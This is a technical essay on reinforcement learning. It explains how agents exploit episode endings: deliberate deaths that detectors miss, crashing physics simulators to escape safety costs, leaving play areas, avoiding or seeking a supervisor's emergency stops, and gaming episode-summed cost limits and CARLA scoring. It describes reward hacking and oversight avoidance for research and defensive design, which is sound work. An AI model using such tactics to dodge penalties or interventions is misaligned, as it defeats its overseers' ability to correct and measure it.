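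A trained classifier is likely to output values close to zero for some deaths, even if it is accurate overall. Its output is always the same for a given image and action, so its errors are not spread evenly over all deaths. It may miss nearly every death of an unfamiliar kind while catching almost all the familiar ones. Training then shifts the agent towards the deaths that go unpenalised. A classifier that caught 99% of deaths early in training could later miss most of them without having changed.

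*Trial without Error* also tested an agent that, after the initial period of human oversight, was penalized for fatal actions but not blocked from taking them. In Road Runner, the penalty was 15,000 larger than the best return that unsupervised agents had achieved. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

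These results are evidence against the idea that a large penalty is enough, but only weak evidence about undetected deaths. In Pong, the researchers traced the continuing catastrophes to forgetting. Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, its recent experience no longer contains examples of it, and further training can erase what it learned. After an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers stopped training, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode. They fell to zero when the agent also stopped choosing actions partly at random.

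The researchers did not repeat this test in Road Runner. They report that the penalised agent sometimes got stuck in a policy of dying quickly and received large negative rewards as a result. Those deaths incurred the penalty, so the agent was failing to learn from it rather than escaping it. It isn't clear that a larger penalty would have helped either. The study used only one penalty size in Road Runner, so it can't show how other sizes would have changed the death rate.

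The objection is more convincing if the designer improves the detector as well as the penalty. Atari emulators can report every lost life, whatever the death looks like on screen. A penalty based on that report would cover every death on Level 1, and a moderate one should outweigh what the agent gains from the exploit. This would not have worked for *Trial without Error*, because the researchers wanted to prevent deaths during training and the emulator reports a death only after it happens. They were also using Atari as a stand-in for tasks such as driving, where no reliable counter exists for everything that could go wrong.

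A designer could instead keep the agent from gaining by the reset, by awarding points for each part of Level 1 only the first time. In the example, a repeat would then earn nothing, and with each deliberate death the agent would miss out on the 300 points it could have earned on Level 2. This requires no death detector, but it changes the game's scoring, so the agent's scores would no longer be comparable with other researchers' results.

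### Gaps in learned failure detectors

The Road Runner experiment is nine years old, and its Blocker was a small network with four convolutional layers of 16 filters each. A modern classifier would probably recognise more kinds of death from the same labels. The labels were also limited because they came from the agent's early, clumsy play. By the time the exploit returned, the agent had played 800 times as many frames as the Blocker's training set contained.

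Collecting more labels becomes harder as the agent improves. In Pong, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and a person needed 0.8 seconds to label each observation, so finding 120 catastrophes took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, so finding 120 would have taken 110 days.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) later found similar gaps in robotics. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* studies filters that override a robot's action when they predict it will lead to failure. These filters learn to recognize failure from recorded examples, so they can miss new hazards and classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. They can even miss known hazards, partly because the robot's learned simulator makes unreliable predictions in unfamiliar conditions. In the block-stacking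 game Jenga, for instance, the training data contain few of the ways the tower can fall.

Seo and colleagues therefore treat uncertainty as a failure in its own right. They train several networks to predict what will happen next and measure how much the predictions disagree, after subtracting the disagreement that comes from ordinary randomness. The filter then calculates a safety margin:

margin = min(ℓ, κ(ε − u)).

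Here ℓ is the failure classifier's output (negative when it detects a failure), u is the measured uncertainty, ε is the highest uncertainty the filter accepts, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the uncertainty is too high, so a situation no longer counts as safe just because the classifier detects no failure.

They tested the method on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and with a real robot arm, and report that it detected potential failures in advance and steered the robot back to safe, familiar actions. They had no labelled examples of unfamiliar situations, so they set ε using only familiar data. The statistical guarantee therefore limits how often the filter rejects a familiar situation, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar and dangerous one. An agent that benefits from undetected failures could still find cases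 where all the networks agree but are wrong.

In Road Runner, such a filter might have caught the unfamiliar deaths that the first Blocker missed. It might also have stopped the agent from entering Level 2, which would have been just as different from the early play used to train the detector. *Trial without Error* proposes calling the person back whenever the agent approaches something new, so that the detector can learn from new labels. That would let the agent make progress, but the person would have to supervise much more of the training, and the system that decides when to call them would have to recognise every new kind of catastrophe.

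## Simulator crashes and out-of-bounds states in physics environments

Researchers often train robot controllers in simulations that rely on a *physics engine*, a program that calculates how bodies move and collide. If these calculations fail, the surrounding code must end the run, restart it or continue with wrong numbers. An agent that can cause such a failure may be able to end the episode without receiving the catastrophe penalty. It may also reach places the designer never expected, where the scoring no longer works as intended.

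### How a physics simulation breaks down

A physics engine advances time in small steps. At each step it works out the forces on every body, updates the velocities, and moves the bodies as though the forces and velocities stayed constant until the next step. If the step is too long, the engine can overcorrect, and the errors grow.

Suppose friction slows a joint at a rate of 500 times its current speed per second. A real joint would slow down smoothly. The simplest update rule multiplies its velocity v by the same factor at every step of h seconds:

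new v = (1 − 500h) × v.

With h = 0.002 the factor is 0, so the joint stops. With h = 0.005 the factor is −1.5, so at every step the joint reverses direction and moves 1.5 times as fast. After 100 steps, or half a second of simulated time, it moves about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as fast as it did at the start. If the speed started at 1, after about 1,750 steps it is too large for a standard double-precision number, and the computer stores infinity instead. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives *NaN* ("not a number"). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the error soon spreads to the rest of the robot.

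Deep overlap between bodies causes a different kind of failure. Many engines let bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a force that grows with the overlap. A body moving at 50 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in a step of 0.002 seconds, so it can be well inside a wall before the engine detects contact. If the contact acts like a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a 1-kilogram body at rest with an overlap of 1 millimetre leaves at about 0.3 metres per second. With an overlap of 10 centimetres, it leaves at about 32 metres per second and may come out on the far side of the wall.

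Real engines use more careful update rules, but they still fail in these ways. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three causes of an instability warning in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research: large joint forces, long time steps, and severe collisions between parts of the same robot. An agent's actions affect the forces and collisions, but the designer sets the time step and can limit the actions. Safety Gym, for example, restricts every action to between −1 and 1, which may make a breakdown hard to cause.

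Sometimes the whole simulator crashes. *Floating point exception*, a user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a crash in Isaac Sim shortly after a fast-moving robot hit a block. The program didn't crash when the camera saw very little of the robot and the block, so the fault may have been in the graphics rather than the physics. Whatever the cause, a penalty for the hit would affect a learning agent only if the training code had saved it before the program stopped.

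### What the code does next

MuJoCo separates errors, which stop the program by default, from warnings, which don't. When it detects an instability during a step, it issues a warning and resets the simulation data. If the surrounding code ignores the warning, the episode continues with the robot back in its starting state. A robot that was about to fall is then upright again, like the Road Runner character after losing a life.

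The reset can also distort the reward. Many tasks, including Safety Gym's, reward a robot for each metre it has moved closer to a goal since the previous step. If a silent reset placed the robot 3 metres closer, it would earn a reward of 3 for the jump. A designer can detect these resets by checking the engine's warning counts after every step.

RLlib, the reinforcement learning library in Ray, has an error class for environments that crash regularly, such as external simulators that the user can't control. When an environment raises this error, RLlib resets it without logging the error. The developers caution that this can cause an endless loop of resets. The effect on learning depends on what the training code does with the unfinished episode. If it discards the episode, the record of the crash is lost too.

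mjlab, a robot-training framework that runs on a version of MuJoCo, offers an optional rule that ends an episode when a NaN appears and resets that environment while training continues. The rule adds no penalty of its own. In mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting*, the developers call it a "band-aid solution". They warn that if NaNs appear exactly when a robot tries to grasp an object, it will never learn to complete the grasp.

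In that example, ending the episode keeps the robot from doing something the designer wants. In another task, the same rule could give an agent a reason to end the episode before it receives a large penalty.

Safety Gym does charge for a crash. In its main source file, *engine.py*, the default reward for a simulator exception is −10, compared with +1 for reaching a goal. A modified copy of Safety Gym that zifanwu (2024), in *CAL*, published with the code for a safe-learning algorithm, handles the exception as follows:

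1. For each action, the code runs several physics steps, ten by default in OpenAI's version.
2. If the engine raises an exception, the code stops the physics and ends the episode.
3. The agent receives the exception reward in place of its ordinary reward.
4. The code records a safety cost of 1 under the label `cost_exception`.
5. It skips the function that calculates the ordinary safety costs, such as those for touching a pillar or entering a hazardous area.

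If hitting a pillar causes the exception, the agent avoids the pillar cost for that step. The substitute cost may not reach the learning algorithm either, because Safety Gym stores the total cost separately, under `cost`. Training code that reads only `cost` and treats a missing entry as zero would record no safety cost for the crash, though it would still count the −10 as reward.

Safety Gym can also end an episode early without a penalty in another case. When the robot reaches a goal, the code tries up to 10,000 random positions for the next one. If every position is too close to another object, the episode ends and the robot keeps its reward for the goal. An agent could cause this only by pushing objects until no free space remained, which seems very difficult.

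| Event | What the code does | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instability in MuJoCo | Resets the simulation data | Left to the surrounding code | Left to the surrounding code |
| Crash error in RLlib | Resets the environment | No charge from the error itself | No charge from the error itself |
| NaN in mjlab, with the optional rule | Ends the episode | No extra charge | No extra charge |
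| Exception in Safety Gym | Ends the episode | −10 by default | 1, under a separate label |
| No room for a new goal in Safety Gym | Ends the episode | Ordinary reward, including +1 for the last goal | Ordinary cost for that step |
| Time limit in Safety Gym | Ends the episode after 1,000 steps by default | Ordinary reward | Ordinary cost for that step |

The Safety Gym copy sets the same `done` flag for a crash and for the time limit. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* recommends separate signals, so the algorithm can treat the time limit as a truncation.

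Contacts can also go unpenalised without the episode ending. In mjlab, as in Safety Gym, the physics may take several steps for each action. A brief collision can start and finish between two readings of the contact sensor, so it neither changes the reward nor ends the episode. mjlab lets the designer store the sensor's readings from every physics step so that these collisions are detected. Safety Gym calculates its costs only after the last physics step, so a very short touch could also go unpenalised there.

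### When crashing a simulator would pay

A penalty of 10 sounds large next to a reward of 1 per goal, but it doesn't grow with the costs that the agent avoids. Suppose a training method subtracts λ from the agent's score for every unit of safety cost. Let R be the ordinary reward still to come and K the number of remaining steps on which the agent expects a cost of 1. Without discounting, carrying on is worth R − λK. If the training code counts the crash's own safety cost, crashing is worth −10 − λ. The agent does better to crash when

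K > (R + 10)/λ + 1.

If R is 5, crashing gives a higher return than continuing once the agent expects more than 16 costly steps at λ = 1, or more than 2.5 at λ = 10. Constrained methods often raise λ while the agent is over its cost limit, so the fixed penalty of 10 deters crashing less as training puts more weight on safety. A designer could avoid this by scaling the crash penalty with λ and with the number of steps left in the episode.

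This calculation shows that ending an episode through an exception would sometimes score better than continuing, but it doesn't show that any agent has learned to do so. An agent would need to cause exceptions reliably with the limited forces available to it, and often enough during training to learn that they help. The Safety Gym code and mjlab's documentation establish how the software treats a breakdown, but neither reports an agent that learned to cause one to avoid a penalty, and it would take a training run to show that an agent would learn this.

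A researcher could easily set up such a run by training several agents that differ only in λ and counting how many episodes end in an exception. Accidental exceptions might become rarer as the robots learn to move smoothly. If exceptions became more common at higher values of λ, and came mostly just before costly steps, the agents would probably be using them to escape the costs. Runs with the costs switched off would help rule out the possibility that a higher λ just makes the robots move more violently.

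mjlab's *NaN Guard* describes a tool that could help with the second part of this test. It saves the simulation states leading up to a NaN or an infinite value, with a default buffer of 100 states, so the researcher can look at what the robot was about to hit. The tool is off by default. A team that only ends and resets the broken episodes will see how many there were, because mjlab logs the count, but not what happened just before.

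### Leaving the play area

The evidence for out-of-bounds exploits is better, because researchers have watched trained agents use them. The best-known case, which Dharna and colleagues retell, comes from a game of hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents in a playground simulated in MuJoCo, with movable blocks, ramps and walls. One team got a head start to hide, and the other had to find it.

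In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the playground had no boundary. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards from the seekers, holding it in front of them to block the view. They could keep going forever, so they always won. Leaving the intended area didn't end the episode, and the hiders avoided the penalty for being seen because the seekers could no longer see them.

The designers added walls around the playground and a penalty that depended on how far an agent went outside it. Dharna and colleagues suppose that the penalty was a backup in case the agents got past the walls. A backup was sensible because errors in the simulator's contact calculations can let objects pass through walls. The hiders later found that they could get a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, so the seekers could no longer use it to climb into the hiders' shelter.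 A penalty on the agents' positions wouldn't discourage this, because the hiders stayed inside and only the ramp left.

The seekers also found a flaw in the engine. Agents could apply a force to themselves even when their feet were off the ground, so a seeker could stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. Neither exploit ended the episode or crashed the simulator. They show that training can find precise, unusual ways to break a simulator's physics, which makes it more plausible that an agent could learn to crash one, but they aren't examples of it.

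In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the "field of control", the area in which the training software directed them. The game's own computer player, which was fairly competent, then took over the units and fought for them. Rewards rose, and the researchers mistakenly thought that the agents were learning to fight.

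The battle continued and the agents collected the reward for its outcome. Running away let them replace a difficult task, coordinating attacks among several agents, with a very easy one. Samvelyan and colleagues fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer step in. They had learned of the problem by watching the agents play, since the reward curve looked like ordinary progress.

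An agent can also prevent a disaster from appearing in the simulation. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to predict what the shooting game Doom would do next, then trained an agent inside these predictions instead of in the real game. In some runs, the agent learned to move so that the simulated monsters never fired. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear.

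The agent had found movements for which the network's predictions were wrong, helped by its access to the network's internal values. These movements made the danger disappear in the simulated run, but they don't work in the real game. The simulated run didn't end early, and no scoring rule was missing.

### Costs summed over an episode

Ending an episode early can lower its total safety cost, even if the agent behaves just as dangerously until then. In Safety Gym's default settings, each step costs 1 if the robot is violating any active safety rule and 0 otherwise. OpenAI reports the average total cost per episode and the average return. Safety-Gymnasium, a similar package, provides a sample program in *Basic Usage* that adds up the cost until the episode terminates or is truncated.

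A limit on this sum has the form

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs at each step, T is the number of steps in the episode, E means the expected value and d is the limit. If the agent can end the episode, it has some control over T. In this invented example, a robot breaks a safety rule on 5% of its steps, and the designer has set a limit of 25.

| | Full episodes | Episodes cut short |
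|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cost per episode | 50 | 20 |
| Within the limit of 25? | No | Yes |
| Episodes in a million steps | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Total cost in a million steps | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The robot with short episodes meets the limit but breaks the rule just as often per step. OpenAI also recommends a third measure, the average cost over all of training. Calculated per step, this is 0.05 in both columns, so readers could use it to see the difference between reported safety and actual behaviour.

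Measuring cost per step doesn't fully fix the problem, because a new episode can put the robot in a safer position. Safety Gym places objects a minimum distance from the robot and checks that the starting cost is zero. Suppose the first 50 steps of each episode are therefore violation-free, and the robot breaks a rule on 5% of later steps. The average cost per step is then 0.0475 for a 1,000-step episode and 0.025 for a 100-step episode. The robot can nearly halve its measured rate by restarting often, but it would be no safer on a long run in the real world.

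Fixed-length episodes prevent the agent from reducing the number of steps, T. If every episode has 1,000 steps, the total cost is 1,000 times the average cost per step. But the designer must still decide how to count the steps left after a crash. If the designer restarts the robot and continues the count, the robot still benefits from its new starting position. A stricter rule assigns the maximum cost to every missing step. If that maximum is 1, a crash after step 400 adds 600 to the episode's cost. The remaining steps could not have added more than that, so crashing can't reduce the total.

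That rule can be harsh if the simulation fails because of a bug in the engine. A robot that sometimes triggers the bug while grasping an object would have a strong reason to stop grasping. mjlab's developers warn about this problem. The designer would also need to fix the bug.

The algorithm in zifanwu's code handles episode length differently. On Safety Gym tasks, its prediction of future safety costs ignores the end of the episode and continues as though the robot were still moving. It also converts the limit d for a whole episode into a limit on discounted cost:

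d × (1 − γᵀ) / (T × (1 − γ)).

T is the full length of an episode, even if the episode ends early, and γ is the discount factor for costs. With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the new limit is about 2.5. Ending an episode early therefore doesn't automatically lower the predicted cost. But after a crash, the prediction depends on whatever next state the broken simulator returns. On its other robot tasks, the algorithm does stop counting future costs when an episode ends.

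Some environments also continue the episode after a listed failure. MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes an urban travel simulator that gives a cost of 1 for hitting a vehicle, person or object. Unlike the related driving simulator MetaDrive, it doesn't end the episode at a collision, so it can count later collisions too. If the episode ended at the first collision, an agent that crashed immediately could have the same total cost as one that drove safely for a long time before crashing.

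Designers have good reasons for ending some episodes early, though. Simulated walking tasks often stop when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that a robot might otherwise walk well for ten seconds, fall, and spend the rest of the episode thrashing on the ground, collecting penalties for wasted energy. These penalties make the good steps before the fall look worse than they were, which makes learning slower and less stable.

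Removing the height rule can also let agents learn movements that the rule had prevented. Batra and colleagues removed it from a humanoid walking task while searching for as many different ways of moving as possible. They had expected a gait in which neither foot touched the ground to be impossible. But the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, so that its feet hardly touched the ground.

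## Emergency stops and how an algorithm values the end of an episode

When an episode ends early, the learning algorithm must value the future the agent will not experience. It either sets that value to zero or estimates it, depending on how the training code labels the ending. This choice can make an agent seek or avoid an ending, even if the ending has no reward of its own.

### The two learning targets

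Many algorithms improve their value estimates one step at a time. After each action, the algorithm calculates a *target*, which is an updated guess at the return from that point, and moves its estimate towards it. For an ordinary step, the target is

r + γV(s′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the value estimate for that state. After a truncation, the algorithm uses the same target. After a termination, it drops the second term, so the target is just r.

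In the 50-step example with a penalty of 1,000, carrying on had an expected return of −50. Suppose the agent can take an exit with a reward of r = −1, and that the state it reaches would have a value of V(s′) = −50 if the episode continued. With γ = 1, the algorithm values the exit at −1 if it counts as a termination and −51 if it counts as a truncation. Carrying on is worth −50, so the agent takes the exit only if it counts as a termination.

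When an algorithm treats an emergency stop as termination, it leaves out all the losses that would have followed, including a catastrophe penalty that the agent was almost certain to receive. Treating the stop as truncation includes those losses through V(s′), the estimated value of the next state. This removes the benefit of ending the episode, but only if V(s′) is accurate.

When a time limit ends an episode, the estimated value of the final state is usually accurate, because the agent passes through similar states in the middle of other episodes and what happens next corrects the estimate. But if a robot's episode ends whenever it crosses a boundary, the training data contain steps into the region beyond the boundary and none out of it. The algorithm never calculates a target for states in that region, so the neural network extrapolates their values from states inside the boundary. If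 it wrongly gave them a value of +20, truncation would record +19 for the exit, and the agent would learn to head for the boundary. Further crossings would not correct the error, because each one ends the episode.

The estimate can also be too low. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the states just outside and just inside the boundary, and gives both the value v. If the agent always crosses the boundary on the next step and receives a penalty of 1, with γ = 0.99, training settles where v = −1 + 0.99v, which gives v = −100. This is the value of receiving the penalty at every step forever, although the agent receives it only once.

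A designer can supply the missing data by letting some episodes continue past the boundary, or can keep V(s′) between the lowest and highest returns the task allows.

### What Gymnasium's flags cover

Gymnasium is a widely used software interface between environments and learning algorithms. Its older versions reported the end of an episode with a single `done` flag. According to the Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for Gymnasium environments, `done` could mean that the agent had solved the task, that time had run out or that the physics simulation had entered an invalid state. Version 0.26 replaced it with two flags:

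- `terminated` means that the agent has reached a terminal state of the task, good or bad, such as a goal or a pool of lava.
- `truncated` means that a condition outside the task has ended the episode. This is typically a time limit, but the page says the flag could also indicate "an agent physically going out of bounds".

Gymnasium classifies out-of-bounds states as truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that such a boundary usually reflects a physical restriction and isn't part of the task. By contrast, Gymnasium's tutorial on time limits lists a robot falling down as a termination.

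The environment's designer still has to decide what belongs to the task. Truncation makes sense when a drone reaches the net around its test area, because the net is a limit of the laboratory, but not when a car leaves a mountain road, because the car has failed at the task.

The new definitions don't cover invalid physics states. These states seem to lie outside the task, which suggests truncation, but the algorithm would then calculate V(s′) from corrupted numbers. A designer who avoids this by setting `terminated` gives the agent a way to end the episode with a future value of zero.

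The flags also have no effect unless the learning algorithm treats them differently. The documentation for a software library on docs.rs describes mixing up the two flags as one of the most common bugs in *policy gradient* code, which adjusts a policy directly towards higher returns.

### An emergency stop with no penalty

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied agents that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops and showed that termination alone can change an agent's behaviour. One test task was Lunar Lander, in which the agent controls a small spacecraft's engines and has to set it down on a landing area. A landing counted as a success if the game's own score for the episode was at least 200.

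The agent never saw that score. It first learned a policy by copying demonstrations, and training then adjusted that policy in response to the stops. The supervisor, a program standing in for a human, had already learned to play well. It stopped the episode whenever it estimated that the agent's action was worse than its own by more than a set margin of 5, 3 or 1 points of expected return. A smaller margin made the supervisor stricter.

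In the normal version of the method, the agent received −1 for a stop and 0 for every other step. A second term in the objective, with a weight of 0.001, pulled the agent towards its starting policy. Training lasted 2.5 million steps, and for the first 200,000 the algorithm trained only the value estimate.

Pronovost and colleagues then set the extra reward to zero at every step, including stops. This left only the pull towards the starting policy, so the agent should have kept that policy. But when the algorithm treated each stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues plot the collapse but don't state the final success rate.

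A separate experiment suggests how avoiding stops can keep an agent from landing. The supervisor intervened only if the craft descended too fast near the ground. Agents trained purely to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground, so they never completed the task.

Pronovost and colleagues give two reasons for using truncation instead. First, their proofs assume that the environment always responds to actions in the same way, and termination breaks this assumption because nothing can follow a stop. Second, they argue that in practice an agent whose episode terminates can't collect any later reward, and this loss outweighs the pull towards the starting policy. They therefore changed the target from −e to −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise. In their main Lunar Lander comparison, the full method succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 62% without the pull.

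The practical argument works only if the rest of the episode has a positive value. In the objective as Pronovost and colleagues write it, once the stop penalty is gone, an agent that copies its starting policy exactly scores 0 at every step, and any departure scores less. Ending the episode should then lose no value. The collapse suggests that the software assigned a positive value to continuing, possibly because of the algorithm's bonus for varied actions. In theory, this bonus and the reward for copying cancel out if they have equal weights, but the published settings for Lunar Lander adjusted the bonus's weight automatically during training. Repeating the zero-reward run with equal weights would test this explanation.

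In the same study, Pronovost and colleagues made the supervisor unreliable in two ways. When it missed 99% of the stops it should have made, the full method still succeeded 95% of the time. When it pressed the button by mistake so often that it would have interrupted about 99% of successful flights, the success rate fell to 61%. The researchers attribute the difference to missing data, because a mistaken stop prevents the agent from seeing any of the later states. Truncation gives the algorithm an estimate for those states, but the agent still doesn't observe them.

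### When agents avoid an ending and when they seek it

Treating an ending as a termination instead of a truncation changes the target by −γV(s′). Whether this makes the ending more or less attractive depends on the sign of the future reward. With r = −1 and γ = 1, the targets are:

| Value of carrying on, V(s′) | Target after truncation | Target after termination | Effect of termination |
|---|---|---|---|
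| +50 | +49 | −1 | Adds a hidden charge of 50 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | None |
| −50 | −51 | −1 | Cancels a loss of 50 |

An emergency stop therefore deters an agent when its estimated return from continuing is positive and attracts it when that estimate is negative. Adding a large catastrophe penalty to a task can change V(s′) from positive to negative in dangerous states, and the agent may then seek a stop that it previously avoided.

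Some methods rule this out by assumption. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an outside observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who may stop the agent after seeing enough bad behaviour. Each action has a cost that the agent can't see, and the probability of a stop is

1 / (1 + exp(b − total cost so far)),

where b sets the observer's patience. At b = 4, the probability is about 2% per step when the total cost is zero and 50% when it reaches 4. After a stop, the agent receives 0 for the rest of the episode. All ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can never gain by being stopped.

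Suppose the observer stops the agent with a constant probability of 2% per step. An agent that earns 1 per step then collects 50 on average, and doubling the probability of a stop halves this to 25. If the agent instead loses 1 per step, doubling the probability halves its expected loss, so the agent benefits from annoying the passenger.

Tennenholtz and colleagues trained their agent to estimate the hidden costs from when the observer did and didn't stop it. They report that this worked significantly better than penalising each stop, in both driving and simple arcade games.

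### Zero-valued endings in imitation learning

In adversarial imitation learning, the sign of the inferred rewards depends partly on a formula that the designer chooses. A network called the *discriminator* learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from that of the expert who gave the demonstrations. Its output D lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that an action looks more like the expert's. The algorithm then converts D into a reward. These are three common formulas, with natural logarithms:

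| Formula | Reward at D = 0.1 | Reward at D = 0.5 | Reward at D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | +0.11 | +0.69 | +2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | +2.20 |

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the standard algorithms implicitly gave a value of zero to everything after an episode ends. This rewards survival under the first formula, however badly the agent imitates the expert, and rewards finishing early under the second.

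One experiment demonstrated the survival bias with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The discriminator's output was fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations were used, so every step earned the same positive reward. The agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than an agent trained to copy demonstrations directly. Its reward contained no information about the expert, but it learned to stay upright because falling ended the rewards.

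The same bias harms an agent that is supposed to end the episode. In a three-state example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues calculate rewards of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second, and close to zero for going back from state 2 to state 1. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77. Going back once before finishing raises the return to about 1.06, because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice.

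The third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training the discriminator easily tells the agent's behaviour from the expert's, so D is low and most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly respond by ending the episode early instead of learning to imitate. The incentive to end early is strongest when the agent most needs practice, as it was with the exit in the 50-step example.

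They fix this by letting the discriminator learn a reward for having finished. They add a marker to each state that shows whether the episode is over, and treat the agent as remaining in the finished state forever. If that state gives a reward of x at every step, ending the episode adds γx/(1 − γ) to the return. With γ = 0.99, this is −49.5 when x is −0.5 and +49.5 when x is +0.5. The agent can therefore learn from the demonstrations whether the expert treats finishing as desirable.

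Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With the always-positive formula and no reward for the finished state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. With the repair, it quickly learned to imitate them.

The repair has a weakness when episodes can end in several ways. Its finished state sets every value except the marker to zero, so a success and a crash lead to the same state and the same future reward. The algorithm can distinguish them only by the last step before the ending. If the expert's demonstrations all end in success, the algorithm may treat the shared state as desirable even when the agent reaches it by crashing. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* focuses on tasks with several possible endings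 and proposes changing the reward formula instead.

These biases can differ even between implementations of the same algorithm. *DERAIL* tested three implementations of GAIL, a standard adversarial imitation method, on the paired tasks EarlyTerm+, where every step gives a reward of +1, and EarlyTerm−, where every step gives −1. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−, where they should have ended the episode. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+.

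### Racing without a crash penalty

A designer can also deliberately use the zero value of an ending. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated racing car with no explicit penalty for hitting the track boundary. A collision ended the episode, and the algorithm treated all later reward as zero.

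At each step, the car earned 5T² points, where T is the throttle setting from 0 to 1. It lost 2 points if the steering jumped from one extreme to the other in a single step, which the simulator allowed but a real car could not do. Sivashangaran and colleagues estimated that the car would lose about 1/(1 − γ) points by colliding, or 100 with their γ of 0.99. Their estimate leaves out the factor of 5 in the reward, so a car at full throttle would lose about 500.

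Training took 20 million steps and included 15,747 collisions, about one every 1,270 steps. The resulting policy completed all ten test laps on the training track and on each of two unfamiliar tracks. Sivashangaran and colleagues also trained a version with a penalty of 1 for each collision. This version was about 2.5% slower on the training track, and it completed one lap on the first unfamiliar track and none on the second.

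They conclude that explicit penalties make the car too cautious. The result is surprising because a penalty of 1 adds only 0.2% to a loss of 500. They compared one selected policy for each reward formula, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gap. Separating the two explanations would require several runs with each formula, and with larger penalties.

The design works as long as the car expects a positive return large enough to matter from wherever it could crash. A car that has learned to use only 10% throttle earns 0.05 per step and loses about 5 by crashing, so the deterrent is weak early in training. Even a fast car should accept a 1% risk of crashing in exchange for 5 extra points, the reward for one step at full throttle. That trade may be reasonable for a small racing car in simulation, but not for a car with passengers.

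The crash must also count as a termination. If a designer treated the track boundary as an out-of-bounds limit and set Gymnasium's `truncated` flag, the algorithm would add V(s′) to the target. It would then value the crash as though the car had kept driving, so the car would lose little or nothing by crashing. Losing future reward can be a powerful deterrent, which is why the racing car needs termination and why Pronovost and colleagues avoided it.

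The design would favor crashing if future rewards became negative. Under the published formula, a car that flipped its steering at every step would receive a negative reward whenever its throttle was below about 63%, so crashing would be better than continuing to drive that way. Steering smoothly would be better still, and the training algorithm eliminated the flips within 50,000 steps.

Other racing rewards would create a more persistent problem. Suppose a designer encouraged speed by subtracting 1 point per step and adding 1,000 for a completed lap. Without discounting, a skilled car that finished in 500 steps would score 500. A beginner that needed 2,000 steps would score −1,000, so it would do better to hit the wall immediately.

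A catastrophe penalty could have the same effect on a skilled driver. Suppose the designer kept the throttle reward and added a penalty of 1,000 for hitting another car, but none for hitting the wall. The car can expect about 500 in future reward if it avoids the other car, and 0 if it steers into the wall. Steering into the wall becomes the better choice once the chance of hitting the other car exceeds one in three. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, as in the 50-step example.

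## Driving and power-grid scores that depend on when the run ends

Competitions that rank control programs also have to decide how to score a run that ends early. A competition for simulated self-driving cars and another for simulated power grids made opposite choices. For several years, a car could raise its driving score by stopping partway along its route, whereas a program that let the power grid fail was penalized for all the time that remained.

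### How the CARLA Leaderboard scored a drive

CARLA is a driving simulator, and its Leaderboard ranks driving programs that researchers submit. In version 2.0, the routes are several kilometres long and contain around 100 staged traffic situations each, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* give the score for a route as

driving score = R × P,

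where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is an infraction factor. P starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a number below 1, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one stop sign scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 48.

Events that end a route early include straying more than 30 metres from it, taking no action for 180 simulated seconds (so a car could end its run by standing still), and an error in the driving program's code. None of these has its own penalty factor, so the car keeps the points it has earned and loses only the chance to earn more.

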